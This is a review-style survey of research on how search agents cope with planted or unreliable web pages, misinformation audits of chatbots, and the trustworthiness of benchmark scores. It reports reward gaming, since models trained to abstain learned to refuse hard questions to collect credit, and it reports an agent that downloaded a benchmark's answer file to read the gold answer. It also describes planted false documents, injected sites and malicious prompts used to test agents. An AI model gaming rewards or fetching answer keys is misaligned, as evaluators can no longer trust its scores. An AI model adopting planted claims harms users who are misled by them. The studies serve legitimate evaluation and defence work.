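When a benchmark gives credit for abstention, an agent can earn it without doing any work. In DeepStress, a system that never answered would score 1 with worthless documents, 0.5 at the middle level and 0 with reliable ones, an average of 0.5. Three small agents average less than that, with AutoRefine and DR-Tulu at 0.47 and ASearcher at 0.15, partly because they often fail to produce a properly marked final answer.

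On the untrustworthy documents, when every page was clickbait but true, Search-R1 answered 79% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini at high effort answered 33%. By the formula, Search-R1 scores 0.79 and GPT-5-mini 0.96. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors, but it also gave less than half as many correct answers.

GPT-5-mini also earned most of that credit by running out of searches, not by explicitly declining to answer. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't equivalent and suggest that running out of searches could earn less credit.

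An agent that has used up its searches may still be able to answer correctly. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave agents questions about a folder of invented financial documents and made them answer when their search budget ran out. Anthropic's Fable 5 was right on 72% of these forced answers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol on 44%. Counting such runs as justified abstentions would hide many correct answers.

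The incentive to give up is stronger in training, where a model can learn to exploit it. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model given extra credit for "I don't know" on questions it had failed in every attempt began to give that response instead of working on hard problems. Rewarding only correct answers has the opposite fault. When a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained this way to search, its accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but its share of "I don't know" responses fell from 19% to 4%.

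In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0.05 for a refusal. The model ended up refusing 99.9% of questions and getting none right, since refusing is much easier to learn than a multi-step search.

The collapse can be avoided. When the same researchers started from a model that had already learned to search from examples, a fixed reward of 0.2 for refusals lowered accuracy from 55% to 49% but raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 56% to 65%. They then made the reward larger for questions the model had seldom answered correctly and reduced it when the model refused too often. This gave better results, with 53% accuracy and 66% of attempted answers right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced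 errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models, though the models it tested didn't use search.

Penalizing searches to prevent over-searching carries a similar risk. In *SAAS* (2026), a uniform penalty led an agent to skip searches it needed, and its performance fell.

Test designers can guard against unwarranted refusals by including questions that the agent should answer. OverSearchQA does this, as does AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses to test when models decline to answer. Scores have to include both answerable and unanswerable questions, since an agent that refuses everything fails only the answerable ones.

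A combined score can have the same effect. Zhang, Fan and colleagues propose one that balances overall accuracy against accuracy on attempted questions. It is mathematically the same as SimpleQA's F-score, although they present it as new. An agent that never answers scores zero, however bad the documents are.

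## False claims in research reports and consumer answers

A long report is harder to score than a short answer because it can quote a planted false claim, question it, refute it or build on it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, by Zhu, Li and colleagues, therefore measures the false-conclusion adoption rate, which is the share of finished reports that endorse a planted false conclusion as their own rather than merely mention it.

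### Planting a false conclusion

Zhu and colleagues took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a set of questions that call for long reports. For each task, a program named MisKnow-Agent generated one false conclusion with specific numbers, then wrote documents that support it.

One task asks how chemists should model an electric field around a catalyst when they don't know which way its molecules are facing. The planted conclusion is that a new version of the chemistry program Gaussian has a setting that solves the problem, but no such setting exists. The setting supposedly improves accuracy by at least 17.3% and is used by 92% of research groups in the field.

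The documents differ in style and apparent publisher. Each is written as a research paper, a news article, a blog or a social media post. The publishers are invented too, and range in authority from the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" to a forum for software enthusiasts. Combining four styles with five publishers at each of three levels of authority gives 60 possible documents per task, or 6,000 in total. After quality checks, 5,933 remained.

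Five models with search tools checked every document, and the program rewrote any that at least one model didn't label false. The researchers also compared each of the 100 conclusions with primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed work, and confirmed that all were false.

The researchers tested two open-source harnesses, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, and mixed false documents into the agents' Google search results. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged whether each report adopted the false conclusion. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

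Without false documents, no report reached the planted conclusion. With one false document, an average of 54.7% of reports did. Adding more made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five. In the fixed-document tests by Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, repetition could reverse a model's choice. This may be because those models had to choose between rival claims, while here there may have been no rival claim.

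The 0% baseline is unsurprising, since an agent is unlikely to invent the same software setting by itself. Such claims are also hard to check, because the web probably has no page saying that the setting doesn't exist. An agent would have to notice that the program's documentation doesn't mention it.

The false documents were also unusually easy to find and absorb. They were written under instructions to include many search terms and a snippet that already stated or implied the false conclusion. The adoption rates therefore apply to well-made false documents, and false claims on an average unreliable web page would probably be adopted less often.

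### Timing, style, authority and rank

The researchers varied one feature at a time and used up to three false documents per run. Each figure is an average over the six combinations of harness and model.

| Feature | Condition | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | In the first search | 40.5% |
| | During the research | 44.2% |
| | In the last search before writing | 85.5% |
| Style | Research paper | 61.0% |
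| | Blog | 53.0% |
| | News article | 44.0% |
| | Social media post | 37.5% |
| Publisher's authority | High | 61.0% |
| | Medium | 57.7% |
| | Low | 46.2% |
| Rank in the search results | Top | 66.2% |
| | Left in order of relevance | 65.5% |
| | Bottom | 64.5% |

Timing had the largest effect. WebThinker adopted 27.7% of the false conclusions when the documents appeared in its first search and 87.7% when they appeared in its last. DeerFlow's rate rose from 53.3% to 83.3%. An agent that reads a false document in its last search has no further chance to find evidence against it. The late documents were also the most recent text the model had read, which might have given them extra weight. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

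Style may affect models partly because some styles include more detail. The paper version of the Gaussian claim describes a test of 100 chemical systems and gives error ranges, while the social media post states the claim in a few lines. The comparison of publishers is less likely to have this problem, because the instructions required equally good writing at every authority level and changed only the apparent source. Models adopted false conclusions from low-authority publishers 14.8 points less often than from high-authority ones.

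Moving the false documents from the top of the list to the bottom lowered the adoption rate by less than two points on average. This is evidence against Shah and Ozgur's suspicion that agents in *The Synthetic Web* trusted the top search result most, but it doesn't rule it out. Those agents chose which articles to open from a list of snippets, and position may matter more for that choice. Rank also still determines whether a page appears in the results at all.

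Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The order-of-relevance and standard high-authority paper conditions appear to use nearly the same set-up, yet their rates are 65.5% and 61.0%.

### Finding a false document and adopting its claim

An agent can avoid a false conclusion by rejecting the document or simply by never finding it. Zhu and colleagues separate the two:

adoption rate = share of tasks where the agent found a false document × share of those where it adopted the conclusion

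The formula is exact here because no agent adopted a false conclusion without having retrieved one of the documents.

| Model | Harness | Found a false document | Adopted the conclusion once found | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | WebThinker | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | DeerFlow | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | WebThinker | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | DeerFlow | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
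| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | WebThinker | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeerFlow | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

Intern-S1-Pro looks much safer in WebThinker than in DeerFlow, but mostly because it found fewer of the false documents. Once it had found one, it was almost as likely to adopt the document's conclusion as in DeerFlow. It was the only model for which the difference between harnesses was statistically significant.

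The DeerFlow harness passes the retrieved documents to the component that writes the report. The WebThinker harness splits the question into narrower searches, compresses what it finds and drafts the report section by section, so a false claim has more chances to drop out.

Stronger models were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scores highest of the three on a general index of ability but had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker. Qwen3.5-397B, which ranks second on the index, had the lowest rate in both harnesses.

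The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the false documents as local sources and left its web search on. It adopted 27% of the false conclusions with one document and 54% with three. It was also far more sensitive to the publisher than the open-source systems were, adopting 54% of the false conclusions from high-authority sources and 8% from low-authority ones. These results aren't directly comparable with the others, because an agent has some reason to trust a file from its user more than a page from a search.

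### Recognizing a false claim and repeating it

The three models in the open-source tests were among the five that checked the documents, and each had labelled every document in the final set false. When they found one of these documents during a research task, they still adopted its conclusion in at least half of the cases.

The models had a perfect record as checkers partly because the program rewrote or discarded any document that one of them accepted. But this selection should have made the remaining documents easier to recognize as false, which makes the high adoption rates more striking.

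The likely explanation is that the two tasks differ. A checker receives one document and must decide whether its central claim is true. A research agent receives a question about catalysts and collects many pages without being told to test any particular one. By the time it writes, the claim may be one of many in its notes. In the WebThinker runs the researchers inspected, DeepSeek-V4 Pro retrieved misleading evidence early and reused it when writing the report.

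Zhu and colleagues tried two defences in DeerFlow. The first adds an instruction to the user's question, telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources support it, and to qualify or omit weak claims. The second sends the finished report to another agent using the same model. This agent picks out the claims that matter most to the conclusion, searches for evidence on each, and corrects, qualifies or removes those the evidence doesn't support.

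| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Checking after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate fell from 76% to 57% with the instruction and to 58% with the later check, but only to 62% with both.

The checking agent searches the same mixture of real and false documents as the first agent, so it can find the false claim again and take it as confirmation. This is realistic, because someone checking a claim on the web can also come across the false pages. However, the scores cover only the planted conclusion, so they don't measure how many true claims the checks removed.

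### One unreliable site among real results

How often agents encounter unreliable pages in ordinary searches is a separate question. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, examined 8,933 highly ranked results for queries like those that users type. They found that 380 of them (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites, with shallow text, heavy advertising or no verifiable sources. If such sites were spread evenly, about a fifth of searches that return five results would include at least one:

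1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵ ≈ 0.20

The real share is probably lower, because poor sites tend to cluster around certain topics. A poor site can also be right.

In another check, the researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 health questions with and without search. They focused on obscure, unsettled questions, which are more likely to turn up poor sources. Search changed the model's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

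For the main test, Dong and colleagues wrote 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, bias, hidden advertising, harmful output and prompt injection (instructions in a page meant to take control of the agent). The user's question was always harmless. The researchers added one unreliable site, written by a language model, to the end of the real results from the agent's first search, then measured how often the final response had the harmful effect they were testing for.

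The test covered 17 models, most of them run in September 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4.1 mini gave a harmful response in 90.5% of runs when its harness pasted in the search results. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could make up to three searches itself, and to 57.4% in a deep-research harness. Reasoning models generally did better, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 4.6% when it ran its own searches. Of the risks tested, misinformation was the one models found hardest to resist.

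The rates probably overstate the danger for weaker models, because the researchers kept only cases in which Qwen3-8B responded harmfully with the unreliable site and safely without it.

The deep-research harness seemed safer mainly because it searched more. To test this, the researchers set the same search limits for both harnesses, then either let GPT-4.1 mini stop before reaching the limit or made it use every search.

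| Harness | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own searches, free to stop | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Own searches, must use all | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, free to stop | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Raising the search limit had no effect on the simpler harness when the model was free to stop. Making it use all nine searches halved the rate of harmful responses. This fits DRNoise's finding that agents stop too early, but the test also favours more searching because the unreliable site appears only in the first search and later searches add only real results.

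A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites had little effect. A separate filter, also run by GPT-4.1 mini, roughly halved the rate of harmful responses. Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, because the same model can identify bad sites when asked but often doesn't use this ability during a search. The gap is only part of the problem, since the filter caught just 44.2% of the unreliable sites even though finding them was its only job.

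Users might not notice anything wrong. Another model rated how helpful the responses seemed, and agents that ran their own searches averaged 92.2 out of 100 with the unreliable site and 91.4 without it.

### Scoring disagreement in a long task

Researchers who plant a false claim know exactly what error to look for. In ordinary research, genuine sources also disagree, and a good report should point this out. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides long research tasks into small parts to score this skill.

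Each of the 100 tasks is a table with eight comparable entities, such as carmakers, and eight questions about each, for a total of 6,400 cells. For every cell, experts recorded a reference answer, the type of each source (from official filings to informal pages), and whether the sources agree, disagree or offer only one independent view.

Each cell can be answered with an exact value, a range or "not available", and is scored 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points. If no authoritative source discloses a figure, a justified "not available" gets 1 point, a wide range with an explanation of the method gets 0.5, and an exact number gets 0. On one such cell, Claude Opus 4.7 answered "not available", DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a range, and Qwen 3.6 Plus gave an exact number from an anonymous blog.

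One of the eight questions in each task tests how a model responds when sources conflict or evidence is missing, which the researchers call calibration. GPT-5.5 scored 34.2% on these questions and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 31.1%. The average over nine models was 27.7%, almost the same as their overall average of 27.2%.

Two annotators also sorted 500 failed cells by type of mistake. Giving an exact figure that the evidence didn't support accounted for 22% of failures by the four best models and 38% of failures by the others. "Silent source choice" accounted for 18% and 14%, and failure to find a source accounted for 14% and 12%.

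The calibration score only partly measures how well models recognize disagreement between sources, because it also covers missing information. Scoring the cells marked as having conflicting sources separately would measure this more directly. The scores also depend partly on speed, since an agent has 30 minutes to fill in 64 cells and gets zero for any it leaves blank.

### Chatbots and false news stories

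Apart from Gemini Deep Research, the systems in these experiments are research set-ups rather than everyday products. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sites, regularly tests consumer chatbots. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard takes ten false claims and asks about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and with a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

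NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers gave chatbots web access and made them refuse fewer questions. A chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a false claim, so some of the increase may come from answering more often rather than from worse judgment.

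The results also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a failure rate of 25%, counting both false claims and non-answers, down from 40% in June. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Each audit tests only ten claims, so these figures can't establish a steady trend.

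The scores for individual chatbots are even less precise. Euronews (2025) lists August 2025 rates ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with ChatGPT at 40%. Each chatbot answered three prompts for each of ten claims, or 30 prompts in total, so Claude's 10% represents three answers.

A newer test leaves out the malicious prompts and adds a comparison with ordinary search. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to write a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

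*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Nothing challenged the false story in 12 of 180 chatbot answers (6.7%) and 18 of 120 search pages (15%). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise.

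The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries mostly debunked the stories, while Bing's mostly didn't.

The comparison between chatbots and search engines is only approximate. A search page passed if at least one relevant link didn't uncritically repeat the false story, although a user would still have to pick that link. A chatbot's answer could be misleading without counting as a complete failure. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. NPR classed such answers, roughly 18% of the total, as "muddled".

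Google objected that the questions were rare and that many failed responses still offered useful context and links. NPR did choose questions from a narrow area, because it was testing resistance to propaganda rather than estimating how often users receive false answers.

The audits usually can't show whether a chatbot took a false claim from a web page or from memory. One clue is that, in the sources NPR collected, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Poor sources may have caused the failures, but the same pattern could appear if those stories had little reliable coverage.

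Published corrections seem to help chatbots reject false stories. Abu-Fadel reports research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected false stories 93% of the time if a certified fact-checker had addressed them, and 76% of the time if not. NewsGuard had prepared a fact check for every story in the NPR test, so chatbots might do worse on newer or more obscure falsehoods.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published corrections. In a separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive political questions. The more typical errors were presenting old information as current and applying a rule from one part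 of the UK to the whole country.

### Errors in everyday news answers

Audits built around false stories show little about how AI assistants answer ordinary questions. The largest study of ordinary questions is still *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) carried out with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They reviewed more than 3,000 responses in mid-2025, according to the accompanying BBC/EBU guide.

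The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses. Of all responses, 31% had sourcing problems (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information (EBU, 2025).

The often-quoted 45% is the share of responses with significant issues, not the share that were false. A response can state the facts correctly and still count because it cites the wrong source. Gemini raises the average, with significant issues in 76% of its responses, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of responses, the other three averaged about 35%.

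The reviewers worked for broadcasters whose journalism the assistants draw on, so they had expert knowledge of the news but also an interest in how the assistants credited it. The study also didn't compare the assistants' answers with ordinary search results. The BBC/EBU report describes improvements since an earlier BBC study, but cautions that its results, which come from many broadcasters, can't be compared directly with those from the BBC alone.

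## How much the scores can be trusted

Pham and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 43.2% on SEAL-0 and GPT-5 mini scored 41.4%. The test has only 111 questions, so the difference is two correct answers, 48 against 46.

### Sampling error

If the 111 questions are a random sample of similar questions, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

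For GPT-5 this gives 9.2 points, so its accuracy on a large supply of such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 52%.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini answered the same questions, so we can compare them more precisely using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Even this comparison can't show which model is better. In the best case for GPT-5, it correctly answered every question that GPT-5 mini did, plus two more. If two equally good models differed on just two questions, the same model would get both right half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time.

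On a test of this size, two separate scores near 50% have to differ by about 13 points before the gap exceeds its margin of error. Detecting a five-point gap this way would take about 770 questions per model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 12-point lead over GLM-5.2 is therefore borderline, though a question-by-question comparison might settle whether the difference is real. The rise from 17.1% to 61.3% since mid-2025 is far too large to be sampling error.

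Scores also change when the same model answers the same questions again. Pham and colleagues state that they designed SealQA for "low run-to-run variance", on the grounds that its questions often make several models fail repeatedly. That reasoning holds for models that score close to zero. If a model has probability *pᵢ* of answering question *i* correctly, and its answers are independent, the variance of its score between runs is

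Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *n*²

A question adds nothing to this sum if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most when the model has a 50% chance of getting it right. The table shows the largest possible standard deviation at several accuracies that models have reached on SEAL-0.

| Average accuracy | Largest standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| 0% (GPT-4.1) | 0 points |
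| 5.4% (o4-mini) | 2.1 points |
| 17.1% (o3) | 3.6 points |
| 43.2% (GPT-5) | 4.7 points |
| 61.3% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 4.6 points |

The true variation is smaller if a model tends to get the same questions right each time. For o4-mini, it is probably close to the maximum. The model scored 5.4% on one attempt and got 16.2% of questions right at least once in five attempts. One simple pattern that fits both figures is a 26% chance of answering correctly on each of 23 questions and no chance on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The model's scores would vary little because they are low, even though its answers to individual questions were inconsistent.

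Some scores in SealQA differ from one part of the paper to another. DeepSeek-R1 with FreshPrompt scores 1.8% on SEAL-0 (two correct answers) in the main results but 4.5% (five correct answers) in another list of models. Pham and colleagues don't explain the difference, but separate runs are a likely reason.

Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation that comes from variation between runs. But all four runs use the same 111 questions, so the average can't show how a model would do on other questions.

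### Two scores for GPT-5

Wizwand lists GPT-5's SEAL-0 score as 51.4% instead of 43.2%, without describing the test. The higher figure comes from results Moonshot AI published in November 2025 to introduce its own model, Kimi K2 Thinking. At the time, the programmer Simon Willison described those results as self-reported.

Moonshot AI put an asterisk beside scores it measured itself because it found no public figure, including GPT-5's 51.4%. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025) reprints the table but says the asterisk marks figures taken "directly from the model's tech report or blog", so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI published the GPT-5 score.

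| | Pham and colleagues | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Tools | ChatGPT's built-in search | Search, web browsing and a code interpreter |
| Step limit | Not stated | 300 |
| Auto-rater | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Average of four |
| Access to Hugging Face | Open | Blocked |

Any of several differences could explain the gap. A code interpreter helps with counting and arithmetic, which many SealQA questions require. Moonshot AI's auto-rater used grading instructions from another benchmark, so it may not have applied SealQA's rule against self-contradictory answers. Chance could also account for much of the gap. If GPT-5's answers vary as much as possible from run to run, a single run and an average of four could differ by up to ten points within the usual 95% margin.

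Leaked answers are a less likely reason for the gap between the scores. SealQA's answers are on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, but the higher score came from the test that blocked the site.

How models compare depends on which reported score is used. Kimi K2 Thinking's 56.3% is five points above GPT-5's score when Moonshot AI tested both models, but 13 points above the GPT-5 score that Pham and colleagues measured.

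The same model name can refer to different versions, too. Moonshot AI reported a SEAL-0 score of 38.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the K2 Thinking table and 49.5% in a later model card, *Kimi K2.5*. DeepSeek-V3.2's BrowseComp score rose from 40.1% to 51.4% between the two, so the later figures probably belong to a newer release with the same name. The later card also lists Gemini 3 Pro at 45.5% on SEAL-0, six points below the score Pang and colleagues quote.

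The best way to make the scores more trustworthy is for one team to run every model several times in the same harness and publish the model version, test date, tools and auto-rater with the scores. A report that copies a figure from another table should also state the conditions of the original test.

### Answers leaked through search

Contamination is a model's exposure to benchmark questions or answers, in training or through search during the test. SealQA is public, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't stop GPT-5 or other agents from reaching it. The paper also prints a dozen questions with their gold answers, so blocking Hugging Face would not hide all the questions and answers.

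GPT-5 probably did not get its result by learning SealQA's answers in training, because its stated knowledge cutoff is September 2024 and SealQA came out in June 2025. Models trained later could have learned the answers. Testing those models without search would help detect this, particularly on questions whose answers never change.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three agents from the AI search company Perplexity found copies of a benchmark online while answering its questions. The agents found a copy on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

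When the researchers then blocked Hugging Face and repeated the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5).

The effect can be larger for an agent that searches longer. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51.3% on Humanity's Last Exam with Hugging Face available and 44.9% with it blocked. Losing legitimate material on the site could explain some of that 6.4-point drop, but the drop is larger than the model's five-point lead over GPT-5 on SEAL-0.

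Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face and checked whether the pages an agent opened contained both the test question and its answer. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions that many websites have copied, the agent found such a page for nearly a quarter of the questions. Finding the question without the answer didn't reliably help the agent.

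Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate is probably too high. It matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 where no benchmark-related site appeared in its results (20.8%), and those 77 may have been harder. The agent found an explicit answer for only three questions. Even if it would have missed all three without those answers, its score would have been two points lower.

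A high leak rate doesn't always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added very little.

Agents sometimes deliberately look for a benchmark's answers. Pang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent guessed that its question came from DeepHalluBench, downloaded the benchmark's data file from GitHub and read the answer. In another run, an agent found a public note correcting one of BrowseComp's gold answers and repeated the correction in its reasoning. Blocking only Hugging Face would not have prevented either case.

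Nobody seems to have measured how leaks affect SEAL-0 scores. A leak rate of 3% would affect three or four of the benchmark's questions and could add at most about three points to a score.

Han and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including blocking sites, automatically checking for the exact question text and publishing logs of what agents read. They found that access controls on the original dataset don't help once someone uploads another copy. They also tried limiting searches to pages from before a benchmark's release, which would not work well for SealQA because many of its current answers come from later events.

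A closed document collection prevents search leaks altogether, as long as the answer file isn't in it. Keeping some questions private also helps. SealQA's updates offer some protection too, because an old copy of the dataset will contain the wrong answer once a fact has changed.

### Gold answers that go out of date

Updating the gold answers keeps scores accurate only if everyone who runs the test uses the latest version. Answers to about a quarter of the SEAL-HARD questions typically change within a year. If the share is similar in SEAL-0, about 28 of its 111 gold answers could be wrong after a year without updates, and a model would lose points for giving the current answer.

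The team has kept revising the dataset. In mid-June 2026, the team's Hugging Face page, VT LLMs, listed two updates, one 19 days old and the other about two months old. The dataset still had 619 entries across SEAL-0, SEAL-HARD and LongSeal, so the team had apparently edited questions or answers without changing the total. Few published scores include the date of the answers used to grade them.

Some questions depend heavily on one Wikipedia table. One is about which female swimmer was youngest when she won the most gold medals at a single Olympics between 1989 and 2019. Pham and colleagues sort the table by sport and number of medals, find three swimmers with four golds each, and compare their ages. The answer is Missy Franklin, who was about 17 in 2012.

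That answer is stable because the period it covers has ended. The count of American films in the French box office's top 100 is less stable. One new hit can change it, and an editor and a model may disagree about whether a co-production is American. The answer to the question about million-dollar baseball cards depends on how a Wikipedia table lists sales. Babe Ruth led with only four cards, so a few more sales of another player's cards could change the answer.

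No independent audit of SealQA's gold answers seems to have been published. The cleaning of SimpleQA suggests what one might find. When Haas and colleagues resolved conflicts between sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% with no change to the model. SealQA's answers went through more rounds of review than SimpleQA's, but they also require more steps to work out.

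An initial expert review may not be enough for such questions. *DeepFact* (2026) argues against treating experts' one-time labels of claims in research reports as permanently correct. Checking such a claim requires finding and combining evidence from many sources, and experts also make mistakes doing this.

One way to slow the ageing of answers is to fix the date in the question, as Hu and colleagues did when they tested models on SealQA. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a set of 900 research questions, ties each one to a date or an unchanging source, such as the 2020 census. But a question about a past census doesn't test whether a model can find the newest figure.

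### How filtering collects mistakes

Strict filters like SEAL-0's tend to keep questions with wrong gold answers. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how strong this effect can be in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could count the wrong labels before and after filtering.

About 11% of all the labels were wrong. Among the images that one common classifier got wrong, the share was 28%. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison got wrong, it was 61%. The relationship is

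θ = π*c* / *f*

where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled items that pass the filter, *f* is the share of all items that pass, and θ is the share of wrong labels among those that remain. In the strictest test, an image with a wrong label was roughly 12 times as likely to pass as one with a correct label.

The same formula gives a rough idea of the risk for SEAL-0. Suppose that 3% of the 254 SEAL-HARD questions have wrong gold answers, the rate that Wei and colleagues estimated for flawed questions in SimpleQA. That would be about eight questions. If all of them passed the filter, they would make up 7% of SEAL-0:

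0.03 × 1 / (111 / 254) ≈ 0.07

If eight questions were faulty, a perfect model would score about 93%. Such errors matter more as scores rise than they did when most models scored near zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed 43 questions, and eight faulty ones could account for nearly a fifth of those.

The 3% is an assumption, and the ImageNet rates don't carry over directly to written questions. Careful human review can also offset the effect. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that a classifier got wrong and people then checked for clarity. About 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. SealQA's reviewers may have had similar success.

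Guo recommends that benchmark builders measure how many labelling errors their filter lets through. For SEAL-0, an easy first step would be to recheck every question where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the gold answer. Models can make the same mistake, so a person would still have to decide which answer is right.

Filtering introduces bias through the choice of filter models as well as through wrong answers. Four of the five came from OpenAI, so a gap between an OpenAI model and a Chinese one on SEAL-0 could partly reflect which models' mistakes shaped the test.

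Publishing separate scores for the 143 SEAL-HARD questions outside SEAL-0 would show whether a ranking depends on the filter. Future versions could also use filter models from several developers, or include a random sample of questions that nobody had tried on a model first.

### Real pages and planted ones

SEAL-0 uses real web pages, with the publishers, dates and mistakes that people encounter. But researchers can't control which pages a model retrieves. Two models tested a month apart may get different search results for the same query, and researchers can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether a misleading page caused it. LongSeal removes the difference in search results by giving every model the same saved pages, but then the models don't choose their own searches.

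Planting a false page in a closed collection shows the page's effect much more clearly, but it makes the test less realistic. Language models wrote the false pages for both *Is Deep Research Reliable?* and SAFESEARCH, and an invented claim has no history on the web, whereas a real rumour may have attracted corrections.

The false page is also present in every noisy task, so the test can reward an agent for being more suspicious than would be useful elsewhere. Suppose an agent rejects 90% of false pages and 5% of true ones. About 95% of its rejections are correct if half the pages are false, but only about 15% are correct if 1% of the pages are false. Researchers can check for this by mixing clean and noisy tasks without telling the agent which is which, and scoring both.

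The failure rates in these tests apply only when an agent meets the false page. To estimate how often false pages cause errors in ordinary use, one also needs to know how often agents meet them:

share of answers affected = share of questions with such a page × share of those where the agent adopts its claim

GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer on about 80% of the DRNoise tasks that it could otherwise solve. If a comparable page turned up for one question in ten, and the agent accepted its answer just as often, about 8% of answers would be affected. If such a page turned up for one question in a hundred, about 0.8% would be.

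Nobody has a good estimate of how often research agents actually encounter misinformation. Cattan and colleagues found it in the search results for 5 of their 458 queries (1.1%), but they had chosen many of those queries because they expected disagreement. The errors they found were also much less elaborate than the planted pages.

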